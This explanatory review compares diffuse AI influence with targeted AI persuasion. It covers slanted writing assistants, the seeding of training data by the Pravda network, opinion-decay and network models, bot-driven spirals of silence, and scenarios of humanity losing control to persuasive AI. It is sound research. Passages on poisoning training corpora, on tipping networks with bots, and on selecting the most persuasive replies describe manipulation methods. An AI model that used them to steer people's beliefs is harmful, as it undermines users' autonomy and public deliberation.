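# Diffuse influence and targeted persuasion as threats from AI: what the evidence shows

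## What is being compared: diffuse influence and targeted persuasion

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about politics and health, summarise the news, polish letters and posts, and hold long conversations. All of these uses can change what people think. Researchers who worry about this distinguish two dangers. Targeted persuasion is a deliberate attempt to move chosen people toward a chosen view or act. Diffuse influence consists of many weak exposures spread over a large population and a long time, whether or not anyone intends the effect. The two require different experiments and different rules, and money spent guarding against one may do little about the other, so it matters which shifts attitudes more.

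### Two cases

Suppose a minister must decide whether to suspend an AI system after an accident, and discusses it with a chatbot over several evenings. The chatbot argues for leaving the system running and answers every objection, and the minister leaves it running. This case is invented, but it could happen. In August 2025 Min, in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (2025), reported that Ulf Kristersson had told local media he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on running the country. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (2026) gives guidelines for parties that develop positions with chatbots and for lawmakers who draft legislation with them. Neither source documents a decision that a chatbot reversed.

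Diffuse influence could come from a writing assistant that ten million people use to tidy up what they post online. Each edit makes the text lean slightly further one way than its author did, and the author publishes it because it reads more smoothly. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from five families for such a lean. They gave the models human-written arguments and posts on contested topics, told them to preserve the author's voice and meaning, and scored the stance of each text before and after on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models still shifted the texts, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The main analysis kept only edits that stayed on the author's side of the question, so the shift it found is in how strongly a text takes that side. This finding doesn't show whether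 readers' opinions shift too.

One product can exert both kinds of influence. A slant in a general-purpose assistant reaches the ten million people and also the minister, who may be using the same assistant.

### What "targeted" runs together

A campaign can choose whom to address, fit the message to what it knows about that person (personalisation), and respond to what the person says in conversation. People use "targeting" for all three, but each can occur without the others. A lobbyist who sends an identical letter to the twelve members of a committee has chosen the readers, but hasn't personalised the message or held a conversation. A public chatbot that makes the same case to whoever opens it holds conversations but doesn't choose its audience. A mass mailing that uses different arguments for parents and pensioners is personalised but involves no conversation.

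Studies often test several features of AI persuasion at once. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of the US and the UK, asked respondents to imagine that a campaign's chatbot contacts them, uses persuasion techniques, and adapts its arguments to what they say. Respondents could have been reacting to any of these features. This matters in practice because some features may have much stronger effects than others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes the AI's advantage mainly to its speed and the volume of information it delivers. If that is right, a rule against using personal data in political messages would leave most of the advantage in place.

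### Influence that somebody intends, and influence that nobody does

Targeted persuasion is deliberate by definition, while diffuse influence may or may not be. One deliberate case of diffuse influence is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. DFRLab, a disinformation research group at the Atlantic Council, judges in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network's operators almost certainly mean to shape language models' answers by flooding the web with text that developers will later train them on. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of that training text, and found 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It is less clear whether this works. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a different Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get the Meta model it tested to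 reproduce any of them. The same model did complete a single article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word.

Chinese state media fall somewhere between diffuse influence and targeted persuasion. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) matched 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of an open training set, to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After they trained a small model further on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. In a blind comparison of commercial models' answers, human raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time. Waight and colleagues concede that each result alone has other possible explanations. From the results together, they infer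 that Beijing deliberately shaped the news for human readers and that the effect on models has so far been "indirect and unintentional".

Some slants come from product design. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. The context Grok supplied agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline that X had given the model. Someone wrote that guideline, but that doesn't mean anyone wanted the result. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk describes influence that is non-accidental without being intentional. His example is YouTube's recommender, which keeps people watching because its designers optimised it for engagement, whatever anyone intends for a given viewer. *Characterizing Manipulation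 from AI Systems* (2023) also treats intent as just one of four axes, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. Laws and company policies define manipulation differently, but a population is exposed to the same slant whatever the motive behind it.

### What studies measure

Research has to distinguish at least four outcomes that everyday speech calls "attitude". A private attitude is what a person thinks or feels about an issue, and researchers usually measure it with an anonymous questionnaire. A perceived norm is what the person believes others think, do or approve of. A crowd of coordinated AI personas could shift it without changing private attitudes. Behaviour is what people do, such as signing, donating or voting. Participation is whether they speak up or take part. Someone who stops posting after a wave of abuse may hold the same opinion as before, in which case a questionnaire about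 private attitudes would show no effect.

Results for one outcome do not carry over to another. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had conversational models try to persuade 14,779 people, and measured both attitudes and actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The models changed both, but the researchers found no evidence that the size of the effect on attitudes was correlated with the size of the effect on behaviour. All eight strategies aimed at behaviour also outperformed the strategy that had worked best on attitudes. Most studies of AI persuasion measure only attitudes, so they are seriously limited as evidence about votes or official decisions.

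One of the two main ways researchers express the size of an effect is in percentage points. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, this is the difference between the average answers of the treated group and the control group. For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition, it is the number of extra people per hundred who sign. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and the others didn't move.

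The alternative is to divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 5 points equals 0.2 standard deviations, which puts the middle person in the treated group at about the 58th percentile of the control group. On an issue that divides people more sharply, with a standard deviation of 35 points, the same effect equals only 0.14 standard deviations. This method makes studies that use different scales comparable, but it also makes an effect look smaller wherever opinion is more spread out.

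Spread also limits how small an effect an experiment can detect. With a standard deviation of 25 points and the usual statistical thresholds, an experiment needs about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Detecting a 0.1-point effect with the same probability takes about two million, because the required sample grows with the square of the ratio of spread to effect. An experiment on 15,000 people, which is large for the field, would miss most effects much below one point. This biases the literature toward targeted persuasion, whose effects are large enough to detect with ordinary sample sizes.

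### Four meanings of "more"

One kind of influence can shift attitudes more than another per contact, per person over time, across a population, or per dollar, and these measures can rank the two differently. Suppose a campaign spends $10,000 to hold one conversation with each of 1,000 people and moves them by 10 points on average. Suppose also that a slanted assistant has 10 million users, each of whom uses it 1,000 times in a year and moves by 0.1 point over that year.

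| Meaning of "more" | Campaign of conversations | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Per contact | 10 points | 0.0001 point |
| Per person over the year, if nothing fades | 10 points | 0.1 point |
| Across the population | 10,000 person-points | 1,000,000 person-points |
| Per dollar, if the supplier adds the slant for $10,000 | 1 person-point | 100 person-points |
| Per dollar, if an outsider spends $10 million to induce it | 1 person-point | 0.1 person-point |

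A person-point is one person moved by one point. By that measure, the assistant has a hundred times the effect of the campaign, although no user would notice anything and no ordinary experiment would detect it. The cost rows depend almost entirely on who is trying to influence people. A company that runs the assistant can change a line in its instructions, while an outsider has to fill the web with text and hope that developers do not filter it out. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises a related worry that power could flow to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if every user had equal access to it.

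Person-points can mislead badly because they count everyone equally. The minister in the first case, moved by 50 points, would add only 50 to the total. If the thousand people are legislators, judges or generals, each may have far more than a hundred times an ordinary citizen's influence on the outcome, which would reverse the ranking in the table. Decisions also have thresholds. Suppose the public is evenly split on a question and opinion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points. The assistant's 0.1-point shift would then carry about 16,000 of its 10 million users across the midpoint, enough to settle a very close referendum but not one that stands at 70 to 30. The person-point total is worth calculating as a first step, but judging the danger also requires knowing who moved and how close the decision was.

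### Routes to catastrophe

Writers on AI safety are interested in persuasion chiefly because it could contribute to disasters that humanity could not undo. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described one way this could happen in her late 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. Ideologies that press their followers to spread them already tend to grow, but they also lose followers, and children only partly adopt their parents' beliefs. Highly persuasive AI could prevent much of this loss. The most expansionary ideologies would then win out more reliably, and people afraid of manipulation by someone else's AI would let themselves and their children see only what fits their own creed. At the extreme, Barnes sees stable authoritarianism, or groups so isolated from one another that they can no longer reason or cooperate together. Such a society would make little moral progress and handle dangerous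 technology poorly.

Barnes thought this threat "maybe 10x smaller" than standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend. But Barnes says in a note that, because the two problems overlap, it might be just as reasonable to expect a quarter of alignment-failure scenarios to include persuasion on a societal scale. These are one person's guesses, and Barnes calls the essay's estimates of technical feasibility "very made-up numbers".

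The mechanism matters more than the ratio, and it involves both diffuse influence and targeted persuasion. Barnes doubted that brief exchanges with an untrusted party could change much. On this account, persuasion is limited by human time. A spouse or close friend probably shapes a person's views far more than any advertisement, but nobody could previously supply such company in bulk. AI could do so through a companion or assistant that people consult for months. The harm could also occur without anyone intending it, since developers who train assistants on customer feedback may get systems that confirm what each customer already believes. One commenter on the essay thought even this too exotic and proposed a more ordinary scenario, in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of ordinary propaganda.

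Influence without intent is central to Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023). They define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they deliberately leave intention out of the definition. Their leading example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never meant the chatbot to suggest this. They describe a catastrophe in which humans gradually lose control. If machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, human beliefs would increasingly follow those of the machines. In practice, human beliefs would then depend on the few people who administer the systems, or on whatever the systems' incentives reward, such as predictable consumers. Burtell and Woodside also expect speed to matter, because a system that talks to millions of people at once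 can spread ideas without relying on them to pass from person to person.

Some in the same field doubt the minister's case altogether. They point out that decades of psychology research have found few techniques that reliably change minds in a short encounter, and that most supposed master manipulators turn out to have had no special power to persuade. On this view, bots use the familiar methods more consistently and at greater scale, so "hyper-persuasion" of individuals is an unlikely route for a hostile AI or its operator. The doubters would rather see research on long-term influence, especially on people who come to depend on AI companions. The 2026 finding that AI out-persuades human experts in written dialogue weakens their argument but doesn't overturn it, because an AI could beat the experts and still have little power over a wary official whom the experts would barely have moved.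 They advise having several people share any high-stakes decision and having someone argue the other side, which is sensible protection against a persuader working on one minister but helps much less if everyone in the room prepared with the same slanted assistant.

### Ambient and personal exposure

To measure slow effects, researchers must first define exposure. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from air pollution research, where ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air and personal exposure is what an individual takes in. For AI, ambient exposure comes from systems that rank search results, fill news feeds or decide insurance claims, and it reaches people who have never used a chatbot. Personal exposure is direct and voluntary use.

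The distinction between personal and ambient exposure is separate from the one between diffuse and targeted influence. The ten million users of the slanted assistant have personal exposure to it, although its influence on them is diffuse. The people who read their posts have ambient exposure to the same slant. Parikh and colleagues qualify the analogy by noting that AI can do good as well as harm, and that the harm may appear only at heavy doses. They compare existing experiments on AI to studying diet through a single laboratory meal. They also point out that one person's use of an AI system changes what that person's contacts see, so in any experiment on diffuse influence, a control group that never uses the system may still be partly exposed to its influence.

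## Models of how small influences add up or fade

The comparison between a campaign of conversations and a slanted assistant did not account for forgetting. The influence of a conversation fades after it ends, but people who use a slanted assistant encounter the slant again every day. A model with two numbers can show how much difference this makes.

### Decay and the daily push

Let x be the distance between a person's attitude and where it would have stood without the influence, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Then

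x(t+1) = r·x(t) + d

where t counts days, d is the push that a day's exposure adds, and r is the share of an effect that survives from one day to the next. Suppose that 40% of an effect survives 30 days, which is close to what follow-ups a month after AI conversations have measured. Then r is the thirtieth root of 0.4, or about 0.97, and an effect halves every 23 days.

A single conversation with an effect of 10 points leaves 4 points after a month and about 0.26 after four months. A daily push of 0.1 points accumulates until the amount forgotten each day equals the amount added. The total then levels off at d/(1 − r), or about 3.3 points, where d is the daily push and r is the fraction of the effect that remains from one day to the next. It reaches 60% of that level in the first month. After it levels off, further exposure only maintains the effect, and if exposure stops, the 3.3 points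 fade at the same rate as the effect of the conversation.

If the conversation happens every month, the attitude eventually rises to 16.7 points after each conversation, falls to 6.7 before the next, and averages about 11. Spreading the same 10 points evenly over the 30 days, at a third of a point a day, also holds the attitude at about 11. The averages match because the model is linear, meaning that a push has the same effect whatever came before it. Over a long period, the average depends only on the total dose (strength times frequency times duration).

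The result depends heavily on how much survives:

| Share surviving 30 days | r | 10-point conversation, after four months | Level where 0.1 point a day settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.926 | 0.001 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0.970 | 0.26 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 0.988 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 0.996 | 6.6 | 28.5 |

In the last row, the daily push needs more than two years to come close to its final level.

With 40% retention, the slanted assistant that moved each user by 0.1 point over a year keeps them only about 0.009 point from where they would have been. The campaign's effect of 10 points per person shrinks to an average of 0.9 over the year. Both effects fall by the same factor, so the assistant keeps its hundredfold lead in person-points. Decay alone favours neither form of influence, and any advantage has to come from reach, cost, resistance or nonlinear effects.

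Timing matters even in the linear model. A conversation with a 10-point effect on the day before a vote still has a 9.7-point effect at the vote, while the same 10 points spread over the previous hundred days have an effect of only 3.2. A campaign can exploit this if it knows the date. But nobody knows in advance when an accident will force a minister to decide about an AI system, so in that case a slant has the advantage of already being in place.

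### Relaxing the assumptions

Repeated exposures may each add less than the last. If the daily 0.1 point shrinks in proportion as the attitude nears a ceiling of 10 points, the attitude settles at 2.5 points instead of 3.3. Saturation within one sitting matters more for comparing diffuse influence with targeted persuasion, because if the tenth argument in a conversation adds less than the first, the same ten arguments have more effect when spread over ten days. *Not all effects are indispensable*, by Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, gives an example from a street experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram. Passers-by looked up when they saw a group staring at an empty sky, but increasing the group from five people to as many as fifteen had little additional effect. If instead an exposure must reach some minimum strength to have any effect, one conversation could change an attitude where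 a hundred weaker exposures would not. Only experiments on repetition can settle which pattern holds.

When messages push in opposite directions, their net effect is the difference between them. An opponent who pushes back by 0.08 point a day cuts the 3.3 points to about 0.7. Political campaigns usually face such an opponent. A slant in an assistant may face none, because few people know it exists, and rival assistants offset it only if they happen to lean the other way.

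Some effects level off instead of vanishing. Suppose that a tenth of every push is permanent and the rest fades slightly faster than before, so that 40% still remains after 30 days. Researchers who followed up only at one month could not distinguish this from ordinary decay. After five years, though, the single conversation would still have an effect of 1 point, and the daily push of 0.1 points would have an effect of about 21 points, compared with 3.3 under ordinary decay. Monthly conversations would also leave a growing residue, so the size of the effect would still depend on the total dose. But years of exposure would have a much larger effect than under ordinary decay, and a product in daily use easily provides that exposure. Cultivation theory, the claim that years of television slowly shape viewers' picture of the world, requires either such a residue or exposure that never stops.

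People also resist once they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. If there is a one-in-five chance in each monthly conversation that the person notices the attempt and ignores all later ones, the persuader gets five conversations on average. A faint slant in an AI's answers is much harder for each user to notice, but millions of people read those answers, and a single auditor who measures the slant can warn all of them at once. It is less clear how much the warning would help, since a user who knows about the slant still can't tell which sentences are slanted.

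### Zaller's receive-accept-sample model

The political scientist John Zaller combined several of these complications in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people hold a mixture of considerations on each issue, meaning reasons to lean one way or the other, rather than one finished opinion. The model has four axioms. According to the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, the reception axiom is that the more engaged people are with an issue, the more messages about it they receive and understand. The resistance axiom is that people resist messages that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. The accessibility axiom is that considerations people have thought about recently come to mind more easily. The response axiom, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that people answer a survey question by averaging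 over whatever considerations are accessible at that moment.

On this account, someone with six considerations against a policy and four in favour will usually lean against it. Two new favourable considerations even the balance, without the person changing their mind about any of the original ten. Influence also fades in this model, as newer considerations crowd out older ones. Zaller's earlier article, *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991), modelled two opposing flows of messages, whose relative intensity over time helps to explain how opinion changes between surveys.

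The model implies that a message can persuade moderately attentive people most. In an invented example, a message reaches 10% of inattentive people, 50% of moderately attentive people and 90% of the most attentive, and 90%, 60% and 20% of those it reaches accept it. It then persuades 9%, 30% and 18% of the three groups. An assistant could change this pattern by placing the message in an answer about something else. People would then receive it whether or not they were interested in politics, but those with less interest would still resist it less. If the message reached 90% of the inattentive, it would persuade 81% of them rather than 9%. This mechanism follows directly from the model's axioms, and it makes a slant in everyday answers more worrying than the same slant in a political broadcast.

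In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller kept his core model but wrote that his earlier book had overstated how far political leaders shape opinion. Leaders can sometimes change attitudes such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes, but they often don't try, even where they would welcome a change. Politicians also follow opinions that may not show up in polls, and do so more often than the book allowed. Leaders do seem able to package views together. Among the best-informed quarter of American registered voters in 2008, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the others. No obvious logic links the two issues, though Zaller concedes that well-informed people could also have reached the combination by reasoning from their own values. Zaller also discusses Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt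 their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote, which is a more serious problem for anyone who measures persuasion with questionnaires.

### Networks with agents who never change

Zaller's model follows one person at a time, whereas network models add the influence that people have on each other. In the DeGroot model, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds an anchor, so that for each person

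new opinion = s·(weighted average of the opinions they hear) + (1 − s)·(initial opinion)

where s measures openness to influence. As *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) explains, a person with s = 1 follows the network entirely and a person with s = 0 never changes. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the standard result for a network in which influence can travel from anyone to anyone and at least one person has an anchor. Opinions settle, and each final opinion is a fixed weighted average of everybody's initial ones. People generally still differ at the end. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) attributes such lasting disagreement to stubbornness more than to a lack of contact.

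This model can represent a slanted assistant as an agent whose opinion never changes. Suppose that people's opinions start at an average of 50, that the assistant's is fixed at 60, and that each person gives the assistant 1% of the weight and divides the rest equally among other people. With an openness of 0.9, the assistant's direct effect in one round is 0.09 point. But people then hear one another's shifted opinions, and the average eventually settles at 50.83, a shift about nine times the direct effect. With an openness of 0.5, it settles at only 50.1. With no anchors, everyone ends up at 60, however little weight they give the assistant.

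The average opinion in this example obeys the same equation as the decay model, with r = 0.9 × 0.99 and d = 0.09. Anchors make a shift fade, and talk among people who have all shifted slows the fading. This gives diffuse influence an advantage that is missing from the one-person model. After a persuasive conversation, a person returns to friends whose views have not changed and who pull them back, whereas a slant in a widely used product has shifted the friends too. If this is right, retention measured in experiments that treat scattered individuals will underestimate how long a shift lasts when it reaches a whole population.

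Targeted persuasion has its own advantages in the same model. A convert whose opinion never changes again plays the same mathematical role as the assistant, and a person everyone listens to carries far more than 1% of the weight.

The model assumes that weights are fixed and that people always move toward what they hear. Bounded-confidence models drop the second assumption and let people ignore opinions too far from their own. In these models, people may ignore a blatant advocate but still be influenced by a source with a slight slant. The results are hard to predict. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) reports simulations in which the number of opinion clusters depends in counter-intuitive ways on how many stubborn agents there are and how different an opinion can be before people ignore it. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs used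 a model of social influence to explain how automated accounts with few human contacts could still spread falsehoods. The few people such a bot reaches stay in touch with everyone else and keep influencing them.

### Tipping a spiral of silence

Influence can also change what people say without changing what they think. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people sense which opinions are popular around them and, fearing isolation, keep unpopular ones to themselves. Their silence makes those opinions look even less popular, so more people fall silent. This "spiral of silence" can end with a view dominating in public even though most people privately reject it.

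*The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation that Ross and others had published two years earlier. Each simulated person, or agent, has a fixed opinion for or against something and a fixed willingness to self-censor. In every round, the agent takes the number of speaking neighbours in the network who agree with it, subtracts the number who disagree, and divides by the total number speaking. It adds the result to a running score, which cannot fall below zero and determines its confidence. The agent speaks as long as its confidence exceeds its willingness to self-censor. Silent neighbours don't count, so one agent's silence can set off a cascade.

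If an agent has five speaking neighbours on each side, adding one bot to the opposing side shifts the balance to −1/11, and a score that began at 0.5 reaches zero in six rounds. Because the running score does not decay, a slight imbalance that persists will silence people as surely as a large one, but later. The assumption of no decay strongly favours diffuse influence, and nothing in the model's rules justifies it.

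In the original simulation, bots making up 2–4% of a highly polarised network could tip the climate of opinion their way in two out of three cases, depending on their position and how densely the network was connected. That does not mean 2–4% could overturn any majority. Cabrera and colleagues, who left out the bots and varied the network, found the model most sensitive to the initial split of opinion. When a view had less than about 30% support, almost nobody voiced it. Having many small communities helped a minority keep speaking, while denser links between communities made a general silence more likely. Agents in their model were no more likely to agree with members of their own community than with outsiders. Real communities are often more like-minded, which should make them harder to tip.

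Models differ on whom a manipulator should reach. In the original simulation, the most central agent determined the final consensus 60–70% of the time, which supports targeting central agents. In *Information Pollution by Social Bots*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) found that targeting random users did more damage than targeting well-connected ones, and that reaching a critical fraction of the network mattered more than producing catchy content. The first model measured consensus and the second measured the quality of the information that spreads, so the best strategy may depend on whether a bot operator wants to win a debate or degrade it.

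Both simulations show what could happen if people behaved according to the simulations' rules. Cabrera and colleagues cite research in which what people saw online only slightly changed their estimate of overall opinion. A response that weak could slow a spiral or stop it from starting. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) compares what members of online communities post with what they say in private surveys, which is the kind of measurement the simulations need.

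### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued for four decades about how small effects add up, mostly without formal models of opinion. The argument began with *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (Abelson, 1985). Abelson asked psychologists at Yale how much of the variance in whether a batter gets a hit in a single turn at bat comes from differences in skill. The median of their 61 answers was 25%. Abelson calculated about a third of 1%, by dividing the variance in skill, 0.025², by the variance of the outcome, 0.27 × 0.73. Skill matters because its effects add up over a season, and by the same figures it accounts for about 64% of the variance in players' batting averages after 550 turns at bat. Abelson listed the persuasive effects of advertising among the processes that might add up in this way.

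Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, extended the argument to everyday life. If agreeableness has a correlation of 0.05 with the success of one social encounter, a student with 20 encounters a day reaches 550 encounters in less than a month. They applied the same reasoning to a television advertisement that 30 million people would see. But a correlation of 0.05 is larger than it sounds. Between two equal-sized groups, it means a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 25 points, that gap is 2.5 points, or 25 times the daily push in the worked example.

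The baseball analogy is flawed for attitudes because an attitude change from April may be gone by September, while a hit still counts. Funder and Ozer acknowledge that habituation and recovery can stop an effect from building up, but point out that its consequences may still accumulate. In their example, a worker comes home exhausted every evening and recovers every night, but the quarrels with a spouse add up over two years. Similarly, a slant could keep attitudes shifted by a constant 3.3 points while the resulting votes, donations and posts accumulate.

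Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) called small effects the indispensable foundation of a cumulative psychology, arguing that many small causes add up in the mind as they do in genetics. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, replied that anyone who claims that effects accumulate needs evidence, or at least reasoning that could turn out false. Supporters of the Implicit Association Test, a measure of unconscious bias, had claimed that its small effects accumulate but had not shown it. Primbs and colleagues also rejected a common comparison with aspirin, whose correlation with preventing heart attacks is only 0.03. That figure is small because most people who take aspirin would never have had a heart attack, just as a bulletproof vest looks useless in a sample of people who are never shot. Psychological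 studies seldom dilute their effects in this way. In large datasets, nearly all variables correlate slightly with one another, perhaps by as much as 0.1 in some fields, so a tiny correlation may not reflect any process that could accumulate.

Anvari and colleagues worried that psychologists had gone from automatically dismissing small effects to automatically calling them important. Of 48 works that cited Götz and colleagues' article by February 2022, 31 used it to justify the importance of an effect, and none considered arguments against. Anvari and colleagues ask researchers to name the mechanisms that would amplify an effect outside the laboratory, such as repetition and knock-on effects, and those that would counteract it, such as habituation, deliberate resistance and a return to a set point. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2024) later recommended, in *Effect sizes and what to make of them*,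 benchmarks specific to each context, or none at all.

*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) challenges the statistics of the baseball example. It argues that Abelson's assumptions are unlikely to hold in psychology, and that long-term effects can be smaller than those on a single occasion even without habituation. Part of the problem is that luck in baseball is independent from one turn at bat to the next, so it averages out and leaves skill, while many other influences on a person persist. Over 550 independent occasions, a constant influence grows about 23-fold relative to the noise. If the noise on any two occasions has a correlation of 0.5, the growth is at most 1.4-fold. A slant in an assistant would have to compete year after year with persistent influences such as family, friends and party allegiance, and the baseball example gives little reason to expect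 it to outweigh them.

The critics are right that accumulation has not been proven. It is a hypothesis about a particular process, and the decay model shows how to test it, by exposing people repeatedly and following up more than once.

### Rose's argument about populations

Small effects can also matter if many people share them, even if they don't grow in any one person. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this case for disease. Comparing Londoners with one another may explain which of them have high blood pressure, but not why the condition was common in London and absent among Kenyans. The difference arose because the whole distribution of blood pressure was higher in London. Rose argued that a small reduction in everyone's risk can prevent more deaths than treating the few people at highest risk.

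The same arithmetic applies to opinion. Suppose support for some radical step follows a bell curve in a population of 10 million, with a mean of 30 points and a standard deviation of 25, and people act on it above 80. About 228,000 people are above that threshold. If the whole curve moves up by 2.5 points, the number rises to about 287,000, an increase of 26%, although hardly anyone would notice a change in themselves. A study that compared individuals within this population could miss the cause, because everyone had the same exposure.

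In the same example, a campaign that knew exactly who stood just below 80 could produce the additional 60,000 or so by having one conversation with each of them that shifted their view by 10 points. This would take about a fortieth of the person-points. Rose's argument is strongest when nobody can easily identify those people, and AI may make identifying them easier. The argument also assumes that the distribution moves as a whole. A slant that pushes each side further in its own direction could leave the mean unchanged and still enlarge both extremes. The argument also does not apply to a decision that rests with one minister.

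Rose saw that a preventive policy can be, as Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes it, brilliant for the population but of marginal use to any individual. A person who switches to a neutral assistant avoids a shift of perhaps 2.5 points, which is a weak reason to give up a product they like. Users are therefore unlikely to remove a slant by switching assistants, even if its total effect is large.

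## Survey experiments on tailored messages and persuasive AI conversations

The worked examples of decay began with a conversation that moves someone by 10 points and loses 60% of its effect within a month. Survey experiments have produced figures close to both. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot and others not to, then ask both groups the same questions. The results are the strongest evidence available on targeted persuasion by AI, and they show that knowing things about the recipient in advance adds little to the persuasive effect.

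### The largest experiment on persuasive conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three UK experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with a combined sample of 76,977, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The treatment group then talked with a model instructed to persuade them of the position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then answered the same questions again. The researchers assigned issues at random, so participants were not chosen by a campaign as persuadable or important.

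Participants received a fixed fee and could stop after two turns, but they continued for seven turns and nine minutes on average. A conversation moved people by 9.4 points across all the versions tested, and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the position.

In three experiments with 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*) found that messages written by a model can persuade people without any conversation, even on polarised issues such as a ban on assault weapons. In the UK experiments, some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of having a conversation with it. A conversation with GPT-4o had 2.94 points (41%) more effect than a message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 had 3.60 points (52%) more. This implies that the message alone moved people by about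 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

It is less clear why conversation does better. A nine-minute exchange contains far more text than a 200-word message, so the advantage may come as much from its length as from the model's answers to what people said. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. That study was smaller than the UK one, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,200 participants if the standard deviation is 25 points. The UK result therefore deserves more weight, but the two treatments in that study differed in several ways.

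A month later, the researchers again surveyed people who had talked with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the original effect remained from one set of conversations and 42% from another. This weakens the objection that participants simply gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they had less reason to do so after a month. But there was only one follow-up, so the remaining effect could still be fading.

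### What made the conversations more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the conversations separately:

| What changed | Comparison | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Model with data about the participant, against a model without it | 0.43 |
| Size of model | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence", against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
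| Persuasion training | Open models that select the reply with the highest predicted effect, against the same models without selection | 2.32 |
| Format | Conversation, against a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Developer's own training | GPT-4o as of March 2025, against August 2024 | 3.50 |

The researchers tried three ways of personalising. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In the second, they trained models on conversations that came with this information plus nine further items, including age, party and trust in AI. In the third, they used the same information to select each reply. None of these methods added more than 1 point. However, a model also gets information from what the person writes during the conversation, even if it has none beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that data collected beforehand adds little to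 a conversation, but it doesn't show that responding to the individual is useless.

This finding matters for diffuse influence because an assistant that made the same case to every user could achieve nearly the full persuasive effect without knowing who any of them were. Its supplier would need users' attention, but would not need detailed profiles or have to work person by person. Effective persuasion is therefore not limited to organisations with good data.

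Small organisations can also train models to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average from the same method, perhaps because their drafts varied less. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

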